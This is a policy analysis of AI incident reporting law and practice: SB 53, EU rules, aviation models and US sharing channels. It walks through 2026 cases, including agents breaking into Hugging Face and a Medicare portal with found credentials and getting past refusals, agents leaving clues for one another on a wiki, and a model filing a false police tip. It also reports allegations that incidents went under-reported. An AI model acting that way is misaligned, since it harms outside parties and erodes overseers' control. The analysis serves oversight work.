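SB 53 was a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as a transparency law in 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53's supporters see incident reports as a source of evidence for later rules. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law is meant to help legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

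By that reasoning, the current threshold seems too high, because most reports would reach the state only after serious harm. Singer and his co-authors say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law did not require OpenAI to tell the state anything about the Hugging Face hack, which was among the most informative AI incidents of the year.

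Near misses can also provide evidence, with much less harm to people. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect them, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Before SB 53 passed in California, an expert report that Newsom commissioned, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a reporting system for adverse events modelled on those in other industries, according to CDO Magazine's *5 Takeaways from California’s Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* (2025).

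On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the figures are right, OpenAI had publicly reported about a third of the known cases. No court has tested the claim, and it does not mean that the agents carried out 80 successful attacks. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that every major AI laboratory had found similar behaviour. If so, its competitors may also have cases that the state doesn't know about.

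The argument against a lower threshold is that it could produce too many reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that as AI systems grow, it may get harder to catch incidents without overwhelming staff with alerts. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024, and the OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A duty to report every near miss would add many events that never reach the press, including each wrong dose that a pharmacist corrected. The result could be a backlog like the one at the National Vulnerability Database.

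This objection is strong against making companies report every near miss, but weak against making them report agents that break into other people's systems. Even if all 80 of OpenAI's alleged incidents had been reportable, Cal OES would have received at most a few reports a week, and OpenAI has the staff to write them. Developers that have signed the EU's Code must already be ready to report serious breaches to the AI Office, so sending a similar report to California should add little work.

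OpenAI itself has asked for part of this change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Monitoring is important because SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, and a company that doesn't look for incidents will seldom have one to report. But OpenAI's wording is narrow. It would cover the freight agent if it had done the same thing during testing, but not a model that wiped the freight firm's orders without reading anything confidential.

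### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report with Cal OES and four outside experts, and Newsom released it on 18 November.

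The report recommends that companies report more kinds of safety incident to government agencies and that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents fall from 15 days to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). This would be shorter than New York's 72 hours and the Code's five days for a cybersecurity breach. Companies would often be unable to find the cause of an incident in that time. In the British test runs of July 2026, staff needed more than two days to notice what their agents were doing. A 48-hour rule would work best if it allowed a brief first notice and a fuller report later, as Article 73 does.

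The report also proposes extending the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, who could tell officials about incidents that a company had not reported. Independent auditors would test models throughout development and use, and would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before court review, but the developer could ask a judge to block it. Cal OES would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance.

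With that power, state officials could act on an urgent report within hours. Now they would have to persuade the developer to stop or rely on other laws, as Bonta is doing with public nuisance and unfair competition claims that may take years. An emergency power is also a reason for the shorter deadline, because an order to stop a dangerous model would do little good if it came 15 days late.

The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation on Anthropic's behalf. He co-wrote *Trust but Verify* before he joined the company. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, so even if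 the legislature adopted all of them, the maker of the discharge tool would have no new duty to report a wrong dose.

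## Voluntary reports, near misses and what a useful report contains

Reporting laws in the EU and the United States mostly apply after harm has occurred, so a government that wants to hear about near misses depends on people who choose to report them. A small share of those people can be enough. Suppose the discharge tool gets a dose wrong in one letter in 2,000, and pharmacists catch 49 of every 50 wrong doses. A regulator that hears only about injured patients will wait for 100,000 letters on average. If pharmacists report just one in ten of the errors they catch, the first report comes after about 20,000 letters. The chance that it comes before the first injury is

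(0.98 × 0.1) / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02) ≈ 0.83

or 83 per cent.

### Why companies report, and why they hold back

A company that reports a near miss bears most of the burden, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and their customers. It may still report in the hope that other companies will share their own warnings in return, or that an agency will help it trace an attacker or reach a victim. It may also want to help prevent a serious accident at a competitor, which could bring stricter rules for the whole industry.

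However, someone suing a company can request its written account of what went wrong as evidence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, alleges that the company told investigators of far more incidents than it had made public. A cautious lawyer could take the case as a reason to disclose everything early or to write down as little as possible. A company that reports before its competitors may also look like the least safe one, even if it is only the most observant.

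Trade secrets are a particular worry with AI agents, because a report detailed enough to reproduce a failure can reveal how the product works. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that someone could attack a company just to force it to file a revealing report. Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve this, because a competitor that filed most of the reports in a category could subtract its own and learn something about the rest.

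Companies also fear that a report will start an investigation. Aviation has dealt with this fear for half a century.

### What aviation offers the people who report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

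The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

The paper form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions before they return the strip, stamped with the date. They keep no record of the name, and they remove other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. If the account describes a current hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

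The FAA pays for the system, but under its own rules it cannot use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, the pilot can show the stamped strip. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within 10 days, broke the rule by mistake and has a clean record for the previous five years.

In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and engineers must report certain kinds of occurrence within 72 hours and may report anything else. Authorities must remove personal details. Under a principle known as "just culture", employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes they report, but the protection excludes wilful misconduct and extreme carelessness. Pustozerova and colleagues take this as evidence that a duty to report is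 compatible with lenient treatment of the reporter, and suggest a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. That seems right for engineers and testers, but it doesn't address the main worry of AI companies, because the aviation rule chiefly protects individuals, while Article 73 places the duty on the company.

CAISI, the US testing centre, already has something like NASA's role for AI. It is not a regulator, so a developer can report to it without reporting to an enforcer. But no agency can do what the FAA did, which was to offer pilots a meaningful waiver because it was the body most likely to penalise them. An AI developer may face action by state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, the EU's AI Office and private plaintiffs, and a promise from one would not bind the others.

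Removing names also protects AI developers less than it protects pilots, because only a few companies train the most capable models, while thousands of crews fly the same aircraft. Pilots see many of their own mistakes and have a strong personal interest in safe flying. But the first person to notice an AI failure may be a customer who has never heard of the reporting channel.

Aviation also has independent accident investigators. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reported. Like NASA, the board would have no regulatory powers.

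### Where AI companies can share information

Several voluntary channels exist in the United States, mostly for security problems.

CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. In January 2025 the partnership published a playbook for AI, based partly on two exercises held in 2024. The playbook has checklists of what to send CISA about an attack on an AI system or a vulnerability in one, and explains what CISA does with the information. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Companies submit accounts of attacks on their AI systems, and participants receive anonymised versions.

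The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information with one another. The Forum's slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop list three kinds:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or help with biological weapons

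The Treasury Department's newer clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, brings together companies, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also called for an AI information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security.

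There is little public evidence of how much companies use these channels. The Forum's slides, for example, describe what members share but not how often. An AI developer that discovers a new attack can report it through several channels, but a hospital software company with a decimal-point error would struggle to find a suitable one. The Forum's category of weaknesses includes flaws that affect a model's "intended functionality", but only members can use its channel.

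Even a report that fits a channel can go unanswered. In spring 2026 a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found cloud access keys belonging to CISA in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) recounts that nine notification emails received no reply. The researcher also tried CISA's disclosure platform, which handles flaws in other organisations' products, but CISA learned of the problem only when a journalist called. In July the agency admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Six days later it and four allied agencies published advice for software suppliers, including to acknowledge each report within two or three business days and to keep these reports separate from customer support.

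### The US law that protects shared threat data

Companies that share threat data in the United States rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the act protects them from antitrust claims and some other liability, exempts what they share from public-records requests, and preserves legal privilege and trade-secret protection. It also allows federal agencies to use the information only for cybersecurity purposes, which is the closest equivalent US companies have to the separation between NASA's reports and the FAA's penalties.

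The act was written to last ten years, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. It lapsed on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown, was restored in November, and lapsed again at the end of January 2026. Congress renewed it on 3 February and in September extended it to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported that a defence bill passed by the House would extend it through 2035.

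Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). By early December Congress had agreed on neither the defence bill nor a new stopgap budget, Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported. Those are the two most obvious bills to attach an extension to. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, so Paul should lose the chairmanship, but by then the act may have lapsed for a third time.

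The damage from another lapse is hard to predict. The October 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). But it lasted only six weeks, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to revive the act. Business groups claimed that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the act, though they were lobbying for its renewal at the time.

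Even if Congress made the act permanent, it would cover only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The address of a server that a hostile agent used for an attack would probably qualify, but a letter with the wrong dose would not. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the act, but MeriTalk's account mentions no new protection for reports of ordinary malfunctions.

### The October 2026 practices

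On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that AI agents cause during training and testing. The last three concern reporting and cover near misses as well as incidents.

As National Law Review (2026) summarises the definitions, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither definition requires harm, so an agent's unauthorised payment could count as a control incident even if the bank reversed it within a minute.

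The agencies ask developers to send different information to different recipients:

| Recipient | What to send |
|---|---|
| Anyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through | A notification, with timelines and transcripts for their response teams |
| Model developers, testing companies and infrastructure providers | Lessons learned |
| CISA, law enforcement and other authorities | Whatever the law already requires |
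| CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incidents and near misses, voluntarily |
| The public | Details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The agencies want companies' voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it broke into. This is sensible because an ordinary cybersecurity report might record that someone used a stolen password, but CAISSI couldn't learn from that whether other agents built on the same model are likely to do the same.

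The practices offer no legal protection to companies that follow them. National Law Review expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, and notes that the document does not address legal privilege. It recommends running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. If companies take that advice, their lawyers will strongly influence what they report to CAISSI.

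In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the practices for being mainly for organisations that train or test agents. By his count, about half of the incidents that developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was running an agent at the time. Although his company sells services to organisations in that position, the gap he describes is real. The practices tell developers to notify victims but give the victims little guidance on preparing for an intrusion, preserving their own records or reporting what they saw.

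His other objection concerns the word "uninstructed". The agencies treat an action as instructed if it came from the operator or from "any adversarial source", so an agent that obeys a prompt injection has not caused a control incident. This rule has some merit, because an agent that follows an attacker's orders has a different fault from one that breaks its limits unprompted, and existing cybersecurity procedures already cover attacks. But a company often can't tell which happened until it has studied the logs, and the victim suffers the same break-in either way. It would be safer to report first and decide the category after investigating.

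NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises the May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants, and sets out future work. MeriTalk reported that NIST intends to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. With the second part, federal guidance would for the first time cover errors such as the wrong dose, at least when a patient had taken it.

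NIST also plans to set up a community of interest on AI incidents and to examine how its guidance on logging and information sharing should change. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants wanted common report formats, and contracts that require vendors to notify customers of incidents and preserve evidence. NIST has set no deadlines for any of this.

### What report forms ask for

Proposals for a common format serve different purposes. The OECD's 2025 reporting framework has 29 criteria, meant to make incidents comparable across countries. The EU's Code of Practice lists what a developer of a highly capable model must tell the AI Office about a serious incident. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the components that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed for a mandatory system.

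| Subject | OECD framework | EU Code of Practice | CSET proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | Title, date, description | Start and end dates, chain of events | Type of incident |
| The harm | Type and severity | Resulting harm | Nature and severity |
| Those affected | Groups of people affected | Victim or affected group | Affected entities and individuals |
| The AI system | Training data and inputs, model type, task, level of automation | Model involved, its outputs, relevant inputs | Technical data |
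| The setting | Industry | Failed or bypassed safeguards | Surrounding context |

The OECD's fields would help a statistician find out, for instance, whether hospitals report more injuries than banks. An investigator would learn more from the Code's fields, which also include the root cause, the developer's response and what the developer thinks the AI Office should do. The Code also covers patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, but only once a serious incident has occurred. The CSET proposal counts a near miss as an incident in its own right.

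For the discharge tool, an official could work out much of what happened from the model's version, the patient record and the faulty letter. But an agent may take hundreds of steps between receiving a request and doing damage, and the mistake may lie in any of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into features of the system, such as its training data; the circumstances, such as a prompt injection; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. It argues that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used to tell these causes apart.

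Pustozerova and colleagues go further, drawing on 23 experts from universities and companies. They write about attacks on agents, but they think their description of an agent could also be used when the agent itself causes the problem. Several of their fields come in pairs, one for what the designers allowed and one for what happened. A report would list the tools the agent could use and those it did use, including the exact commands and replies. It would also record the agent's permitted and actual autonomy, and which other agents it could call on and which it did. If an agent did damage with a tool it should never have had, the operator can remove the tool. If the agent needed the tool for its work, the developer has to change the agent's behaviour or add a check instead.

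They would also record whose identity and permissions the agent was using, and who or what gave it the task. An agent working under an employee's account can look like the employee in another company's logs. The agent's memory should be recorded too, because an attacker can plant a false instruction there weeks before the agent acts on it. The AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but the researchers warn that an attack built up slowly may not be discovered until after that.

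Their list is based on expert opinion, and the paper reports no trial in which investigators used it to find the cause of an incident. Some of the fields also carry risks: complete prompts can contain customers' personal data, and the authentication tokens an agent used work like passwords. A report could identify a token without reproducing it. The researchers distinguish between the evidence a company should keep and what it should disclose, and they suggest that published reports use broad categories instead of free text. A sensible rule would be to log nearly everything, send the agency what it needs to judge the danger, and publish less than that.

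### A sample report and how an official sorts it

The invented freight agent that copied a Dutch firm's price list makes a good test. A short first report from the model's developer to CAISSI might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Suspected control incident, first report |
| Time | Log-in on 3 November at 16:12; detected on 4 November at 08:30 |
| Event | Agent found a password in a public file, logged in to a freight firm's order system and copied confidential prices |
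| Instructions | Customer asked for the cheapest freight. No instruction to log in found so far in the prompt or in pages the agent read |
| System | Model name and exact version; customer's own software; web browser tool |
| Tools and permissions | Allowed to read public pages and fill in quote forms. Used the form function to enter someone else's password |
| Human approval | Required for bookings, not for browsing |
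| Harm | Prices copied; cost to the firm unknown; nobody hurt |
| Repeat tests | 3 log-ins in 200 runs on a copy of the site with a dummy password |
| Action so far | Freight firm notified; this customer's agent suspended |
| Evidence kept | Prompts, full action log, model version |
| Not yet known | Whether other customers' agents have done the same |

The official at CAISSI first checks whether the event is genuine. The developer's log shows what the agent sent. The freight firm's server log can confirm what happened at the other end, and it is valuable because neither the agent nor its developer wrote it. The official then searches earlier reports for the same behaviour in the same model and finds none.

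The repeat tests make the case urgent, though the harm alone would not. Three log-ins in 200 runs is a rate of 1.5 per cent, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. If agents using this model come across exposed passwords 10,000 times a month, that would mean about 150 break-ins a month, with a plausible range of 30 to 430. The estimate is rough because the test site may have made the password unusually easy to find, but even 30 break-ins a month would be serious.

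The official therefore marks the report urgent and asks the developer to search its logs for other cases of an agent entering a password its user had not supplied. The developer can do this within a day because the report identifies the model version, the tool and the behaviour. The official also asks the developer to check the public file for hidden instructions. If there are any, the case is a prompt injection, and CISA needs to know that someone is planting them.

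If the developer had written only that an AI agent had accessed a third party's system and copied some prices, and that nobody was hurt, the official would have had no reason to put that report ahead of the others waiting that morning.

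## How quickly authorities and victims were told about the 2026 agent incidents

In the invented freight case, the developer noticed the break-in the next morning. Developers were much slower in the real cases of 2026, in which AI agents acted without permission on outsiders' systems. The table gives the dates that companies, victims and officials have made public. Where all four dates are known, the last column gives the number of days from the event's start to the developer's discovery, from discovery to notice, and from notice to the developer's or government's announcement. Otherwise it gives the total from event to publication.

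| Case | Event | Developer found out | Notice to victim or authority | Publication | Who found it first | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim | 9 + 0 + 1 |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Late July | Commission before publication; victims' date not public | 30 July | Anthropic, in a search of its records | 91–120 for the earliest |
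| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI, in a search of its records | 55 + 29 + 14 |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Date not public | 18 September | Irregular, a testing firm | 110–140 |
| OpenAI, DseWiki | 11 May–2 July | Not public | Disputed | By 7 September | Outside researchers | Up to 119 |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | Not public | No formal report to the Commission by 18 September | 11 September | Outside researchers | 103–133 |
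| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic | 72 + 9 + 2 |

### Hugging Face and the unknown attacker

Hugging Face detected the attack on its servers itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it knew only that an AI agent was responsible, not whose agent it was.

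The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two after the attack. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its own models were probably involved, and made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

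Hugging Face told OpenAI on 20 July that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, the two companies might have made the connection three days sooner by comparing technical details then.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation responsible, but the on-call responders advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system, and they shut it down. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

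Hugging Face's first notice was incomplete. It described access to a limited set of internal data while the company was still assessing the effect on customers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face added a detailed timeline on 27 July and corrected a statement about third parties on 30 July. The early notice was still useful, because news of the incident led OpenAI, and apparently Anthropic, to search their records for similar behaviour.

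### The Medicare email

In one of the incidents OpenAI found this way, an agent researching spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A full account required investigation, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, as Hugging Face did.

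The warning went to a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, admitted that staff looked at it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of messages released on 23 November:

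- Staff first saw the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

The official figure of 84 days appears to count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events, the gap was 83 days.

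Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. That was reasonable for a portal of health statistics, but it gave officials little reason to warn anyone outside the agency quickly. It mattered more that an AI agent had got around repeated refusals, which could happen on any government website. When an adviser asked on 19 September whether Services Australia had contacted the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief said it had not, because staff had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw.

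Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent's visits to three other government-related sites looked "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. The documents released in November record that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

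On 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with reports of six other incidents. Under the framework, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", but OpenAI promises an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication can protect a victim that is still fixing a flaw, and Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without agreement. The 14 days between the email and Albanese's announcement were therefore easier to justify than the 29 days before the email.

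### Incidents that developers or outsiders found later

Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic published the cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The search was quick once it began, so checking the records as each test finished could have revealed the earliest breach about three months sooner. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident.

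A fault in tests run by Irregular, a security company, also led Google's Gemini to breach the systems of three companies in May. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google said it had made sure the companies knew and had notified authorities, but the dates are not public. A contract requiring Irregular to alert victims directly, as well as the developers, would remove one possible source of delay.

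According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google argued that it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage, which makes the incident less serious, but the model had already used other people's passwords to enter real companies' systems.

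Four outside researchers documented the agents' activity on DseWiki, a German collaborative website for software developers. They counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems, ABC Color reported. The agents stored results and left links and clues for later agents, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Because the agents named their developer, the site's operator could have worked out whom to contact, which Hugging Face could not do at first. A staffed contact point at OpenAI for website owners would have helped only if someone had been watching the site.

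Another group of researchers says that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. If OpenAI is right, this may not have been a break-in. Keeping searchable records of agents' contacts with outside sites would make such disputes easier to settle.

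In a later case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder through a police website during an automated test on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it. That prevented harm, but it also meant police had little reason to look into who had sent it.

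Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reported that police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic told police 81 days after the model submitted the tip, but had known about it for only nine of those days. An automatic check for submitted forms during the test could have eliminated most of the other 72.

### What the European Commission received

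European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public. The officials added that it might follow up more formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Financial Express describes these briefings as voluntary.

OpenAI also formally reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office under the AI Act. In September, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

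Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident. Speaking about the wiki on 7 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Some commentators took him to mean a report about the wiki. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. Regnier's quoted words fit either account. Euractiv's seems more likely, because it distinguishes between the two incidents and came out after his remarks.

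On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. One set asked about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that the Commission has not named the recipients. More than 30 companies received a different set, about copyright and training data.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, says the Commission considered the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and demanded more. If the AI Office still lacks what it needs, it can evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. When these reports appeared, the Commission had not announced finding any violation.

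### Which incidents the law required OpenAI to report

Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Lawfare, 2026) that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

That outcome is plausible because the Act's definition of a serious incident depends on the harm done, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. At Hugging Face, agents obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An agent that broke into a similar company but found nothing valuable might cause too little harm to meet the definition. A report would then be required only if the breach counted as serious under the Code of Practice.

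Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these tests. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx, experts therefore doubt that it applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

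The official's view seems better, since tests are usually exempted because they affect nobody outside the laboratory. But OpenAI would have had a stronger claim to the exemption if the Hugging Face attack had involved only an internal research model. Such a model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

Bas Hennis, who writes for the compliance consultancy Future Prep, thinks OpenAI may have reported more than it had to (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). He assumes the report concerned DseWiki. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to a breach of fundamental rights. He considers a dormant wiki full of agents' messages far from serious harm to property. A developer might still choose to report such a case because, under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

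If Euractiv is right, OpenAI did not file that report and may have read the duty as narrowly as Hennis does. His reading of the definition is convincing on the known facts, but it means the AI Office could miss an important warning. Agents were already working together on DseWiki two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An early report might have led officials to ask what else OpenAI's agents were doing outside their tests.

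Hennis notes that the Code calls for developers to consider near misses when they reassess risks, although the Act never mentions them. The Code also lists monitoring public forums as one way to watch for problems after a model's release. A developer that monitored them could have found the wiki before outsiders did.

### Where the time went

Developers found three of the seven incidents by searching or reviewing their own activity. Outside researchers found two, a testing firm found one, and a victim found the other. No government agency was the first to find any of them, and Australia's inquiry will examine why its security agencies missed the Medicare breach. The public learned of the Gemini breaches through press reports.

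In the three cases with complete dates, most of the time it took the developer to notify the victim passed before the developer knew what had happened, which limits how much a reporting deadline can help. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 48 hours of documenting the breach, as California's agencies recommend for critical safety incidents, the email would have arrived by 14 August. That is 27 days earlier than it did, but still 57 days after the break-in. In Philadelphia, the same deadline would have shortened the 81-day delay by a week. Better monitoring, like the alert that led staff to stop the British test runs, could have saved more time in both cases.

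Late notice can also leave victims unable to check what the developer tells them. The security executive writing in TechRadar says that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. On 18 September, Services Australia was still comparing its logs with OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, it would have lost its records from 18 June on 16 September.

### The incidents missing from the table

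These seven cases are ones that somebody noticed and that a developer, victim, researcher or journalist made public, so they are not a representative sample of agent incidents. TechRadar counted about 30 cases of unauthorised action that four developers disclosed between July and October, but the article's author thinks the true number is probably above 80. He reached that estimate by tallying company reports and other documented cases, so it leaves out anything nobody recorded.

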